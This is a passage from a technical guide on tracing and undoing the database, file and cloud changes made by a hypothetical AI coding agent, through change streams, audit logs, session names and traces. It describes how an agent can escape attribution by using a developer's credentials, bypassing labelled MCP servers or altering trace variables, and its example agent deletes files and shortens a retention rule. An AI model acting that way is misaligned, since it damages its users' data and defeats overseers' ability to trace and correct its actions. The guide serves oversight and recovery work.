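MySQL's defaults are better for this purpose. Version 8.4 keeps a change log (the binary log) by default and records full rows in it. Administrators sometimes set row logging to "minimal" to save space, and Percona's *MySQL binlog_row_image set to MINIMAL* warns that this leaves out data needed to recover from human mistakes. By default, MySQL leaves column names out of the log, so a repair program needs the table's definition from the time of the change. If somebody has since removed a column, using the current definition could match values to the wrong columns.

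### Large values

PostgreSQL stores large values, such as a customer's long notes, separately from the rest of the row. Unless the table's replica identity is set to FULL, an update event omits any large value that hasn't changed, and Debezium inserts the placeholder "__debezium_unavailable_value" instead. A repair program that treated the placeholder as real data could write it into customers' notes.

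Debezium can look up the missing value in the database, but the software engineer Gunnar Morling explained in 2025 why this can give the wrong answer. A PostgreSQL query can't retrieve past values. If the notes change at 10:00 and Debezium processes an event from 09:59 after that, it gets the new notes. Morling recommends saving the latest value from each row's earlier events and using that instead, which works even when Debezium is running late.

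FULL should avoid the problem, but a Debezium bug report for version 2.3.4, *Unchanged toasted array columns are substituted with unavailable.value.placeholder*, describes large lists being replaced by the placeholder even with FULL. A company should therefore test its setup by changing a row with large values and restoring it from the stream.

### What the stream leaves out

If an agent runs "DELETE FROM customers" on a PostgreSQL table with 10,000 rows and replica identity FULL, the replication stream contains 10,000 events, each with an old row. If the agent runs "TRUNCATE customers" instead, the stream contains one message. PostgreSQL's *Logical Replication Message Formats* specifies that this message lists the affected tables and two options, but no rows.

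Old values are harder to recover after a change to a table's structure. PostgreSQL's *Restrictions* notes that the replication built on this stream excludes such changes. An agent that removed the phone column would destroy every customer's number without producing a row event. MySQL logs the command that removed the column, but not the numbers.

PostgreSQL's stream also omits ongoing changes to sequences, the counters that supply values such as new customer numbers. If an agent reset the customer counter to 1, the stream wouldn't show it, and the next sign-up could fail because customer 1 already exists. The stream also omits large objects, a separate kind of storage for big files. An agent's harness should therefore save a copy before it runs a command such as TRUNCATE or DROP COLUMN, as CoAgent's "prepare" step does.

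The events may not last long either. PostgreSQL can delete old log files once every reader has confirmed receiving their contents, so the history survives only if a reader has stored it. Many companies send Debezium's events to Kafka, a system for storing event streams, which deletes them after a week by default. MySQL's log files expire after 30 days by default. Longer retention leaves more time to discover a mistake, but the old rows may contain personal data that the company has to delete sooner.

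If a reader stops working, PostgreSQL keeps the unread log, which can fill the disk. Deleting the reader's slot frees up space but loses the events the reader hadn't read.

### Triggers, temporal tables and flashback

An audit trigger is a small program that the database runs whenever a row changes. It can copy the old row to a history table, along with the account that made the change. But somebody has to install it on each table, and it slows down writes because the database writes the history row in the same transaction. Change data capture (CDC) avoids that delay by reading the transaction log afterwards.

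Temporal tables, which SQL Server and MariaDB support, do this copying automatically. When a row changes, the database moves the old version to a history table and records the period when it was current. A query can then retrieve the customer table as it was at 3 p.m. yesterday. The history doesn't identify the agent that made a change unless one of the table's own columns does.

Oracle's database comes closest to a ready-made undo. Its Flashback Transaction Query lists each change in a transaction, the account responsible and an SQL statement to undo the change. These statements find a row by its location and don't check whether anyone has changed it since, so running them could erase the colleague's two edits. A separate feature, Flashback Transaction, can reverse a whole transaction and checks for later transactions that depend on it.

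The query relies on the undo data that Oracle keeps for rollbacks. The default retention target is 15 minutes, though the data can last longer if there is space. It might be gone by the time an investigator looks the next morning.

### Finding the rows one agent run changed

PostgreSQL's change events contain a transaction number, a log position and a commit time, but no account name. Even if every agent has its own database role (an account with its own permissions), the events won't include the role. Separate roles are still useful because the company can restrict or revoke an agent's role without stopping the customer application, and an audit trigger can record the role.

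A session tag is a label on a database connection, such as "run-412". PostgreSQL doesn't include the tag in the stream either. Tags can also end up on the wrong changes, because applications often reuse connections. If run 412's tag isn't cleared before the connection is reused, a trigger that records tags will attribute the next user's edits to the agent.

The most reliable method is to write the run's identifier inside the transaction. PostgreSQL has a function that adds a message to the log without changing any table:

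```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT pg_logical_emit_message(true, 'agent', '{"run": 412, "call": 3}');
-- the agent's SQL goes here
COMMIT;
```

The message has the same transaction number as the 52 row events. An article featured in Postgres Weekly describes a short program that uses this number to attach the message's contents to each event. Because the first argument is "true", the message disappears if the transaction rolls back. If the argument were "false", the message would stay in the log, which is useful for recording failed attempts.

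The harness should send this message, since a model writing its own SQL could forget it or use the wrong number. Even then, if the agent's SQL contains a COMMIT, anything after it belongs to a new transaction with no identifier. *Auditing via logical decoding*, a discussion among PostgreSQL users, suggests having a trigger on each table write the message while the transaction is still in progress, which would let the trigger add the agent's role even if the harness's message was missing.

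MySQL can add the original query to its log, and the harness can put the run number in a comment in that query. This option is off by default. Changing it for a single session requires special privileges, so an ordinary agent account can't turn it off once it is on.

None of this is possible afterwards if the agent used the customer application's account without an identifier. An investigator could probably recognise 52 changes in one transaction. But if the agent had merged customers one at a time over an hour while the sales team was also merging some by hand, both would have produced the same kind of event from the same account, and reversing everything from that hour would undo the team's work too. Two agents sharing an account would be equally hard to separate.

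### Generating the inverse SQL

Suppose the company used FULL and tagged the transaction. A program can select the 52 events for run 412, call 3, and turn each into an inverse statement. For simplicity, say the customer table has five columns. Customer 1042 has no phone number, and the agent changed the status from "trial" to "merged". The inverse is:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET status = 'trial'
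WHERE id = 1042
  AND (email, phone, status, points)
      IS NOT DISTINCT FROM
      ('ana@example.com', NULL, 'merged', 100);
```

The last three lines are a guard that compares the current row with the after-image, so the statement changes nothing if somebody has edited the row since. They use `IS NOT DISTINCT FROM` because it treats two missing values as the same. In SQL, an ordinary equals sign doesn't, so the guard would fail for every customer without a phone number.

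The check has to be part of the UPDATE statement. If the program read the row and then updated it, it could overwrite an edit that a colleague made in between.

The inverse of a deletion inserts the old row with its original customer number:

```sql
INSERT INTO customers (id, email, phone, status, points)
VALUES (1187, 'lee@example.com', '555-0142', 'active', 40)
ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING;
```

Here the after-image is an absent row, so the guard has to check that customer 1187 still doesn't exist. The last line does this and also skips the insertion if another customer now has the same email address. Without that line, a single conflict would cause an error, and if all the statements were in one transaction, PostgreSQL would roll back the whole repair.

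Each statement reports how many rows it changed:

| | Statements | Report 1 row | Report 0 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a status | 40 | 38 | 2, edited by the colleague |
| Reinsert a customer | 12 | 11 | 1, whose email address is in use |
| **Total** | **52** | **49** | **3** |

The program should pass the last three to a person instead of forcing them through. It can also test the repair first by running all 52 statements in a transaction, checking the counts and rolling back. The real repair needs its own identifier in the log so that nobody later mistakes it for an unexplained change.

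### Order, foreign keys and triggers

The program should start with the newest event and work backwards. Suppose the agent changed customer 1187's status from "active" to "duplicate" and then deleted the row. The deletion's before-image contains the status "duplicate", so the program reinserts the row with that status and then changes it to "active". If it started with the oldest event, there would be no row to update, and reinserting the row afterwards would leave the status as "duplicate".

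Foreign keys can require an exception to undoing the newest changes first. A foreign key is a rule that one row must refer to another that exists, such as an order that must belong to a customer. Companies can set up a database to delete a customer's orders along with the customer. PostgreSQL then deletes the customer first and the orders second. Undoing the newest deletion first would put the orders back before their customer, and the database would reject them. The program can instead insert customers before orders, or postpone the check until the end of the transaction if the foreign key allows it.

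In MySQL 8.4, these automatic deletions don't appear in the binary log, because the storage engine carries them out itself. The log would contain the deleted customer but not the orders, which would have to come from a backup.

Triggers can cause a repair to do too much. Suppose a trigger keeps a count of customers. When the agent deletes one, the count falls from 500 to 499, and the stream contains one event for the deletion and another for the new count. A program that reverses both events sets the count back to 500 and then reinserts the customer, which runs the trigger again and raises the count to 501. A trigger that emails a welcome message to each new customer would also send another to everyone the program restored.

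PostgreSQL lets an administrator turn off a table's ordinary triggers while leaving its foreign-key checks on. Turning off all triggers also disables those checks and requires superuser access. If the repair program turns a trigger off and on again within one transaction, other users' changes to that table wait until the transaction finishes, so they don't skip the trigger.

It is better to decide for each trigger whether to leave it on. The trigger that sends the welcome email should be off, but an audit trigger should stay on so that it records the repair. For the customer count, the program could leave the trigger on and ignore the count's own events, which also gives the right total when new customers have joined since.

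### Could the agent work on a copy?

Recent research on agents and databases mostly concerns keeping changes separate until a person or system accepts them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as one transaction, which commits only if the result meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the system rolls back the changes or compensates for them.

An ordinary database transaction is poorly suited to a long task. *BranchBench* (2026) notes that databases are designed for short transactions, and that a long one forces them to keep old row versions they would normally clear away. A transaction also can't hold several alternative versions of the data for an agent to compare. In tests, rolling back to a saved point within a transaction was fast but suited only some agent workflows.

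A branch is a separate version of the database that shares unchanged data with the original. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people did.

Current systems perform poorly when agents try many alternatives at once. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes a benchmark that simulates five agent applications, some of which may need hundreds or thousands of branches. Neon, Xata, Tiger, Dolt and PostgreSQL all failed to complete it, even at a modest size. Neon needed 43 times more storage on workloads with many changes to table structure.

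The customer merge would have needed only one branch, so we can't infer much from these failures about whether branching would have worked there. A reviewer could have examined the 52 changes before they reached the main database. But as with a file overlay, if the reviewer had missed a mistake, undoing it the next morning would still have required the old values.

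## Using cloud and online-service audit logs

In the customer merge, the agent also cut a storage bucket's retention rule from 90 days to 7. That setting is stored on a cloud provider's machines, where the company can't trace system calls or read a transaction log, so it has to rely on the provider's records. The main one is an audit log of the requests that customers send. Some providers also offer a configuration history, which records each resource's settings over time.

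### What an audit log entry contains

Suppose the bucket is in S3, the file storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS logs requests in CloudTrail. The table shows what the entry for the agent's fourth call might contain, using field names from AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| userIdentity | The account or role that made the request | Role "DeveloperRole" |
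| eventTime | When the request finished, in UTC | Thursday, 15:42 |
| eventName | The action | PutBucketLifecycle |
| requestParameters | The values sent with the request | Bucket "customer-exports", delete after 7 days |
| responseElements | What the service returned | Null, if the action returns nothing |

This is a command log. It records the new value of 7, which the agent sent, but omits the old value of 90, which wasn't needed to carry out the request. Datadog's *An AWS S3 bucket lifecycle policy expiration is set to < 90 days* describes an alert with the same limitation. The alert searches CloudTrail for retention rules shorter than 90 days, so it would catch the agent's change. But it would also go off if somebody raised a rule from 5 days to 7, since the log entry looks the same.

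An earlier entry may supply the old value. A PutBucketLifecycle request replaces all of a bucket's retention rules, so the previous request for the same bucket shows the rules that the agent overwrote. It can also show that the agent deleted a second rule by leaving it out of its request. Changing 7 back to 90 won't restore that rule.

But the earlier entry may be too old. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail covers the last 90 days of bucket-level requests by default. If the company set its rule a year ago and didn't save the logs elsewhere, it needs another source.

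### Recovering the old value from a configuration history

AWS Config is a separate service that records the state of a resource whenever it detects a change. AWS (2016) added S3 buckets to it, including their retention rules. An investigator can get the history of one bucket with a single command:

```
aws configservice get-resource-config-history \
  --resource-type AWS::S3::Bucket --resource-id customer-exports
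```

The result is a list of records, each with a capture time and the configuration at that time. Put together with CloudTrail, they might look like this:

| Time | Source | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:10 | AWS Config | Delete after 90 days |
| Thursday, 15:42 | CloudTrail | DeveloperRole asks for 7 days |
| Thursday, 15:45 | AWS Config | Delete after 7 days |

The last configuration before the request contains the old rules, and the next one shows that the change took effect. The investigator should also look for other PutBucketLifecycle requests since March, in case AWS Config missed one, and for any since Thursday, in case a colleague has already corrected the rule.

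An investigator has to match configuration records to CloudTrail events by resource and time. Configuration records used to include the identifiers of related events, but AWS's *Components of a Configuration Item* notes that this field is now empty. CloudTrail Lake can store both kinds of record in one place, but AWS closed it to new customers on 31 May 2026.

AWS Config can record continuously or once a day. Daily recording keeps only the latest state from each 24-hour period, which can lead someone to restore the wrong value. Suppose the rule starts the day at 60 days, a colleague raises it to 90 in the morning, and the agent cuts it to 7 in the afternoon. The daily records show 60 and then 7, so someone relying on them would restore 60 instead of 90. CloudTrail has the colleague's request to change it to 90.

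AWS warns that daily recording also produces nothing for a resource created and deleted within the same period. If an agent started a server at noon and deleted it an hour later, only CloudTrail would show that the server had existed.

Other providers' histories have similar gaps. Alibaba Cloud's *View the configuration change history of a resource* describes a service that checks each resource every 10 minutes and records any difference from the previous check. It misses a change that is reversed before the next check. For a resource that already existed when the company turned the service on, the history starts at that moment, so turning it on after an incident won't recover the earlier changes.

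### Finding the files that the shorter rule deleted

CloudTrail doesn't show which files S3 has already deleted under the shorter rule, even if a company pays to log every file request. AWS's *How S3 Lifecycle interacts with other bucket configurations* explains that CloudTrail captures requests that reach S3 from outside, whereas S3 carries out retention rules internally.

S3's server access logs do include them, but these are a separate record that the company has to turn on for each bucket. A permanent deletion under a retention rule appears as "S3.EXPIRE.OBJECT". AWS delivers these logs on a best-effort basis and warns that they may be incomplete.

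The agent doesn't appear in the entries, because S3 made the deletions. The entries also include files that had reached 90 days, which S3 would have deleted anyway. The files lost because of the agent are those that were between 7 and 90 days old when S3 deleted them. If the bucket received one file a day, it would hold about 90 files, and the 7-day rule would delete about 83 of them.

If the bucket has versioning, a setting that makes S3 keep old versions of files, the rule only hides each file behind a "delete marker", which appears in the log as "S3.CREATE.DELETEMARKER". Removing the marker restores the file, unless a separate rule for old versions has already deleted it.

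### What providers log by default

Providers usually log changes to settings automatically but charge extra to log requests involving individual files and records, because there are so many more of them. CloudTrail's terms for these are management events and data events, respectively. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes a similar division between Admin Activity and Data Access logs.

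| Record | On by default? | How long it lasts | Old values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudTrail management events | Yes | 90 days, unless the company saves copies | No |
| CloudTrail data events | No | As long as the company keeps the log files | No |
| S3 server access logs | No | As long as the company keeps the log files | No |
| AWS Config | No | 7 years by default | Yes |
| Google Cloud Admin Activity | Yes, and nobody can turn it off | 400 days | For some changes, such as permissions |
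| Google Cloud Data Access | No, except for the BigQuery database | Depends on the company's settings | Not usually |

The 7-year figure is from AWS, and the 400 days are from a Google Cloud guide published by Packt.

Despite their name, Data Access logs also cover requests that create or change a customer's data. If an agent overwrote 500 files in Google's storage service, the customer would have no audit entries for the overwrites unless somebody had enabled Data Access logs first. Google's basic Logs Viewer role doesn't include permission to view these logs in their default location, so an investigator with only that role could wrongly conclude that there weren't any.

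Google has a third log, System Event, for configuration changes that its own systems make, such as adding servers when traffic rises. The log is always on, and it helps an investigator avoid blaming the agent for changes Google made automatically.

Audit logs also take time to arrive. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* lists delivery times of 15 minutes for management events, 5 minutes for data events and a few hours for server access logs. An investigator who searches ten minutes after an incident may find nothing. CloudTrail can also deliver an entry late or correct one afterwards, adding a field with the reason, such as a delivery delay or a service outage, so the search is worth repeating the next day.

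CloudTrail normally leaves out request parameters that exceed 100 KB, so the entry shows that somebody changed a resource but not the new value. Deleting many files at once is less of a problem. With data events on, a request to delete 500 S3 files produces an entry for each file as well as one for the whole request, although a company can filter out the individual entries to save money.

Audit logs vary more across business software. Microsoft Entra, which manages employees' accounts and permissions, logs the old and new values of each modified property, so its audit log can sometimes supply the before-image by itself. GitHub keeps records of Git activity, such as pushes, for a much shorter time than other audit events. Slack's audit log covers events such as sign-ins and settings changes but not the text of messages, so the text of an agent's message has to come from Slack itself or from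 the harness. Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Drive, has its own logs. Google Cloud's *Audit logs for Google Workspace* explains that these logs appear alongside a company's cloud logs only if the company has enabled data sharing between the two.

### An agent that looks like its user

The example entry for the retention rule names "DeveloperRole", which doesn't show whether the developer or the agent made the change. A coding agent on a developer's computer normally uses whatever credentials it finds there, so the provider logs its requests under the developer's identity. If the developer was working in the same AWS account that afternoon, the developer's changes and the agent's look alike in the log.

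AWS describes several ways to tell them apart. They depend on how the agent reaches the service:

| How the agent connects | What CloudTrail shows | What an investigator can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command with the developer's credentials | The developer's identity | Nothing reliably |
| Temporary credentials with a session name | The role and a name such as "run-412" | One run from another |
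| The company's own MCP server, with session tags | Tags such as "AccessType: AI" on the entry that starts the session | Agent sessions from human ones |
| An MCP server that AWS operates | The developer's identity and "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com" | Requests through that server from the developer's direct requests |

**Session names** are the most useful for reversal. Before a run starts, the harness requests temporary credentials from AWS through an operation called AssumeRole and sets a session name. That name appears in the identity field of every request made with those credentials. Each run needs a different name. AWS's sample code always uses "mcp-server-session", which would distinguish the agent from the developer but not one run from another. The sample's credentials also expire after an hour, so during a longer run the harness would have to request new ones under the same name.

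Session names work for shell commands too, as long as the shell has only the temporary credentials. If the developer's own credentials are still in a file on the same computer, the agent can use those instead, and its requests will again look like the developer's.

**Session tags** carry more detail, such as the name of the MCP server. They appear in the AssumeRole log entry, and the investigator uses the session name to find the requests that followed. The company's own code sets the tags, so they are only as trustworthy as that code.

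**Labels that AWS adds itself** are harder to fake, because the agent can't remove or invent them. AWS launched four managed MCP servers in preview at its re:Invent conference in 2025 and, as it explains, later introduced two labels that these servers attach to every request they pass on. One shows that the request came through a managed MCP server, and the other identifies which one. Companies can also use the labels in permission rules, for example to let a developer delete files but block the same deletion when it comes through an MCP server.

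The labels have a large gap, which AWS acknowledges. An agent with shell access can bypass the MCP server by running an ordinary AWS command, and that request has no label. A missing label therefore doesn't show that a person made the request.

A managed server also logs the tool calls it receives. In an example from AWS, the log entry includes a session identifier and the exact parameters the agent sent. If the person signed in through OAuth, a standard way to give an application limited access to an account, the log also links later requests to that sign-in. This distinguishes one authorised application from another, though a single sign-in could cover many runs.

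Companies can easily miss these entries because the example is a data event, which CloudTrail doesn't log by default. AWS also classes requests a managed server forwards to other services as data events, but its S3 documentation treats every change to a bucket's settings as a management event. It isn't clear which category applies when an agent changes a retention rule through the managed server. A company can find out by making a harmless change that way and checking whether it appears in the log.

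Google's MCP servers similarly write log entries under a separate service name, such as "bigquery.googleapis.com/mcp", which makes them easy to filter. Google Cloud notes that the Data Access logs for these servers are off by default. BigQuery also removes callers' identities from its logs unless certain conditions hold, so an investigator may find the change but not who made it. In 2025, Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives an agent its own identity in the company's directory instead of using another account's.

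### Extracting one run's changes

Suppose the harness gave run 412 its own session name. An investigator can then get the run's changes from the provider's logs in five steps:

1. **Fix the identity and the time window.** Find the AssumeRole entry for "run-412" and search for that session name, from the start of the run until its credentials expired. Then search for other identities that the run could have used, including the developer's and those of any scheduled jobs or servers it created, which can keep making changes after it ends.
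2. **Keep only the writes.** CloudTrail has a "readOnly" field, which is false for requests that can change something. The field is optional, so the investigator should also keep entries that lack it, along with requests that returned an error.
3. **List the objects.** One request can affect several resources, and each needs its own line in the change set. CloudTrail's log files aren't in any particular order, so the investigator has to sort the entries by time.
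4. **Look up the prior state.** For settings, this means the last configuration record before the change, checked against earlier requests. For files, it means the previous version, if the bucket has versioning.
5. **List the gaps.** For each system that the agent could reach, note whether the relevant log was on, how far back it goes and whether the investigator had permission to read all of it.

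Without a session name, the first step becomes guesswork. The investigator can compare the developer's entries with the harness's log, or check which network address and program sent each request. But the agent and the developer may share a computer and use the same command-line program, so the address and program may not distinguish them.

The last step matters because an empty search result can mean that the agent did nothing or that nobody was recording. As AWS re:Post, Amazon's support site, points out, logs cover only events that happened after somebody turned them on. For the customer merge, with CloudTrail's default settings and AWS Config running, the list of gaps might look like this:

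| Missing from the provider's log | Reason | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Files that the agent itself changed in S3 | Data events were off | Old versions in the bucket |
| Files deleted under the 7-day rule | CloudTrail never records them | Server access logs, if they were on |
| 52 customer rows | SQL goes straight to the database | The database's change stream |
| 12 messages | A different company runs the mail service | That service's log and the harness's log |
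| The script, config.yaml and three exports | They were on the agent's own machine | File capture |

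## Using agent traces to join the records together

For the customer merge, an investigator may have a file journal, a database change stream, a cloud audit log and a mail service's log. Nothing in them connects a deleted row to a shortened retention rule. Many companies also have a trace of the agent's run for debugging. A trace doesn't contain enough information to reverse the 70 changes, but it can help an investigator match them to the agent's calls.

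### Traces and spans

A trace is the record of one run, and a span is one timed step within it. Each span has a name, a start time, an end time and a set of fields. It also holds identifiers for the trace, itself and its parent, which is the larger step that contains it.

A trace of the customer merge might have one span for the whole run, with five spans inside it for the tool calls and six for requests to the model. There are six requests because the agent queries the model before each tool call and once more at the end.

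OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording traces and sending them to a platform where developers can search them, such as Honeycomb or Braintrust. Its conventions for generative AI define the names and fields of spans, so different companies' tools produce comparable traces. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a "chat" span for a request to a model and an "execute_tool" span for a tool call. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds "create_agent", mostly for agents on remote services, and "invoke_agent", for running an agent. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, also lists "invoke_workflow" and "plan" spans, and separate conventions for the client and server sides of an MCP call.

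### "make clean-data" as a span

The table shows the main fields of an "execute_tool" span and what they might contain for the agent's second call.

| Field | Does the tool have to record it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | Required | execute_tool |
| gen_ai.tool.name | Recommended | Bash |
| gen_ai.tool.call.id | Recommended if available | call_7f2 |
| error.type | Required if the call failed | Absent |
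| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | Only if the user opts in | make clean-data |
| gen_ai.tool.call.result | Only if the user opts in | Exit code 0 |

By default, then, the trace shows that the agent ran something in a shell and that no error occurred, but it doesn't include the command "make clean-data". Claude Code's traces also need extra settings to include this content, and Braintrust lists three, for prompts, tool details and tool output. A company that turns them on has to protect any passwords and personal data the traces capture.

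None of the four file changes appears, even with every field filled in. Exit code 0 means the program succeeded, and "make" did succeed, because it deleted the exports as instructed. OpenTelemetry also defines the result field only for successful calls, so a command that deletes two files and then fails may leave only an error type.

### Conventions that are still changing

OpenTelemetry gives these conventions the status "Development", so they can still change. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for example, replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". The conventions have since moved to their own repository, and TrueFoundry lists the MCP conventions with the same status. Anthropic describes Claude Code's tracing as a beta feature whose span names may change. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability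 Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic's developer platform began exporting traces in October 2026, also as a beta.

OpenTelemetry asks tools built for version 1.36 or earlier to keep using the old field names by default, so two tools running today may use different names for the same field. Someone who searches old traces for only one name would miss data recorded under the other. Companies can rename the fields as the traces arrive, and Honeycomb explains how.

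### Why a trace isn't a change record

Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes Claude Code's telemetry as a way to track usage, costs and tool activity. Losing a few spans barely affects a cost estimate, but one of them could be the only evidence of a deletion.

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If a company keeps a random 10%, there is a 90% chance that it has no trace of run 412. Some companies instead keep traces that contain errors or unusually slow steps, but the customer merge may have had neither. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be set when a span starts, so that the sampling program can use them to decide whether to keep it. For a tool call, the only such field is the operation name. The span's name would normally include the tool, so the sampling program might receive "execute_tool Bash" but nothing showing whether the command deletes anything.

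Prompts and responses can also exceed a platform's size limits, and OpenTelemetry lets tools shorten them. For production systems, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference in the span, much as the minimal log entry refers to a before-image. The code that uploads the content should run even if the sampling program drops the span. The upload would then preserve what the agent and the model wrote, but not the old contents of config.yaml.

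A crash can lose the most important span because tracing software normally sends a span after its step has finished, in a batch with others. If the harness crashes while "make" is running, the span for that step is never sent, even though the exports may already be gone. The minimal log entry survives because the harness saves it before the call.

Spans can also get lost on the way to the platform. Many companies send them through OpenTelemetry's Collector, a program that receives, groups and forwards them. Praveen K B (2026) warns in *OTel Collector metrics* that a Collector can pass its health check while its queue fills up and it refuses new data.

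A tool produces no span unless someone has written code to create one. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) notes that adding this code takes substantial engineering time for each new agent framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work.

### Carrying the run and call numbers into other records

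Tracing software already passes identifiers between programs. A short string called "traceparent" contains the identifiers of the trace and the current span. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has finalised a standard that puts this string in a field called "_meta" in an MCP request. OpenObserve notes that this works whether the client connects to the server locally or over the web. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes a similar link in its Copilot software, which can place an application's own span inside the span for the tool call.

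OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers* covers programs that a shell starts. The harness puts the trace context string in an environment variable (a named setting that a new program inherits), and the program reads it at startup. But `make` and the commands that delete files ignore this variable. Even a program that produces spans may not export them, because Claude Code doesn't pass its export settings to programs it runs in the shell. An agent's command can also change the variable, so a matching identifier is useful evidence but not proof.

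The harness therefore has to put its own identifiers somewhere that each system will record:

- **Database:** a message inside the transaction, with the run and call numbers.
- **Cloud account:** the session name "run-412".
- **File journal:** a note in the action log of which snapshot marker follows each call.
- **Mail service:** an idempotency key for each message, from "412-5-01" to "412-5-12".

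The run number should be separate from the trace ID, because one run can produce several traces. In Claude Code, for instance, a developer may make several requests in one session, and Anthropic recommends filtering by session ID to see them together. If the action log also stores the trace ID, an investigator who starts with a damaged row can look up the prompt that led to it.

### The joined timeline

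If the harness did all this, and the file journal, change stream and other logs were on, the investigator could collect every entry labeled run 412, then add any other changes to the same objects. The last column shows how many of the changes a trace alone could identify if the company had turned on argument capture.

| Time | What happened | Record and label | Agent's changes | In the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
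| 15:31 | New version of dedupe.py | File journal, marker for call 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15:34 | Three exports deleted, config.yaml rewritten | File journal, marker for call 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 15:38 | 40 rows updated, 12 deleted | Change stream, message for call 3 | 52 | 0 |
| 15:42 | Retention rule cut to 7 days | CloudTrail, session "run-412" | 1 | 1 |
| 15:47 | 12 messages sent | Mail log, keys for call 5 | 12 | 12 |
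| 17:05 | Colleague edits 2 merged rows | Change stream, no label | – | – |
| 18:20 | New customer uses a deleted customer's address | Change stream, no label | – | – |
| **Total** | | | **70** | **14** |

An investigator could identify 14 changes from the trace because those calls specify what they affect: a script, a bucket and a list of recipients. The other 56 changes are the four files and the 52 rows, for which the investigator needs the journal and the change stream. With the default settings, the investigator could not identify any of the changes from the trace.

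The cloud label is less precise than the others because a session name identifies the run but not the call. Only one call changed the bucket, so the match is easy. If the agent had changed the bucket several times, the harness could have matched each call to its CloudTrail record by saving the request identifier, which AWS returns with each response and also includes in CloudTrail.

The timeline also collects the old values that a repair needs. The saved files cover 5 changes, the change stream's before-images cover 52, and AWS Config covers the retention rule. The 12 messages have no earlier state to restore.

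The two unlabelled events are later work that a repair must not overwrite. But as with AWS's labels, a missing label doesn't prove that a person made the change, so the investigator should check unlabelled changes to the same objects before attributing them to somebody else.

### When the clocks disagree

Each system uses its own clock. Suppose the harness records that call 3 started at 15:38:00 and ended at 15:38:04, but the database records the commit at 15:39:32. An investigator who searched the change stream for those four seconds would miss the merge and might find a colleague's edits instead.

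The label on the transaction shows that the two records belong together, so the investigator can use them to estimate the difference between the clocks. If the call waited for the commit, the commit must have happened between the start and end of the call. Let *s* and *e* be the start and end times on the harness's clock, *c* the commit time on the database's clock, and *d* how far the database's clock is ahead. Then:

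c − e ≤ d ≤ c − s

Here, the database clock is between 88 and 92 seconds ahead. If another labelled call gives a range of 91 to 95 seconds, and the difference stayed the same between the calls, the difference must be 91 or 92 seconds. The investigator can subtract it from the times of the unlabelled database events to place them on the timeline.

Within one system, the order of log entries is more reliable than their timestamps. The log positions in the change stream show that the colleague's edits came after the merge, regardless of the timestamps. Time zone mistakes are easier to make. CloudTrail uses UTC, so an investigator in Paris in winter has to add an hour to its timestamps to match them with local times.

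### Retries

A retry can make a trace misleading. Suppose the database commits the merge but its reply gets lost. The harness runs the same SQL again and finds no duplicates, because the first attempt already merged them. The trace then contains a failed span followed by a successful one that reports 0 rows changed. A reader could reasonably conclude that the merge never happened.

The change stream shows 52 changes in the first transaction and none in the second. To show that these were two attempts at the same call, the harness should give them the same call number but different attempt numbers. The tool-call identifier in the trace can't always link the attempts, because the model may respond to a failure by requesting the call again, which normally creates a new identifier.

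The same rule applies to the messages. If the harness sends one of them twice with the same key, there may be 13 attempts in the trace but only 12 messages in the mail service's log. The investigator should count the messages in the service's log.

### Sub-agents

Some agents hand parts of a task to other agents. According to Anthropic, Claude Code records a sub-agent's model requests and tool calls inside the span for the parent's call to it, so the whole chain forms one trace. If one sub-agent had merged the customers and another had contacted them, the trace would show which sub-agent took each action.

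Two sub-agents may both number their first call "1", so the harness should use numbers that are unique within the run, such as 2.1 and 3.1. It should also give each sub-agent its own cloud session name. The investigator should attach each change to the innermost call. The parent's span may record "merged 40 customers", but counting that as well as the sub-agent's database call would double the total.

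A trace can have a larger gap when an agent runs remotely. OpenTelemetry labels an agent's span "INTERNAL" if the agent runs in the same process as its caller, as LangChain agents do, and "CLIENT" if it runs on a remote service, such as AWS Bedrock Agents. The caller can record how long the remote agent took and what it returned, but the agent's tool calls appear in the trace only if the service receives the trace identifier and shares its own spans. If a "CLIENT" span has no child spans, the investigator has to request the service's records and check every system that the remote agent could have changed.

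## Checking that the log is complete and unaltered

An investigator can rely on the joined timeline only if every change produced an entry (completeness) and nobody has altered or removed those entries (integrity).

A log can be unaltered but incomplete. If a company signs every entry but logs only its agent's file-editing tool, the customer merge produces one entry, for dedupe.py. That entry has a valid signature, but the other 69 changes are missing from the log.

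*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that signatures can't reveal that an action is missing from the log. The omission changes neither the signed entries nor their hashes, so every check still passes. The paper also cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of them, because it protects whatever the harness wrote, true or false. A log kept outside the harness caught all 28.

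### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each entry to the one before it. The log stores a hash with every entry:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry(i))

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, || means joining two pieces of text, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Here are three entries, with invented four-character hashes in place of real ones, which have 64 characters:

| i | Entry | Calculation | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
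| 1 | Edited dedupe.py | H(0000 \|\| entry 1) | 4a1f |
| 2 | Deleted an export file | H(4a1f \|\| entry 2) | 9c07 |
| 3 | Deleted customer 1187 | H(9c07 \|\| entry 3) | e52b |

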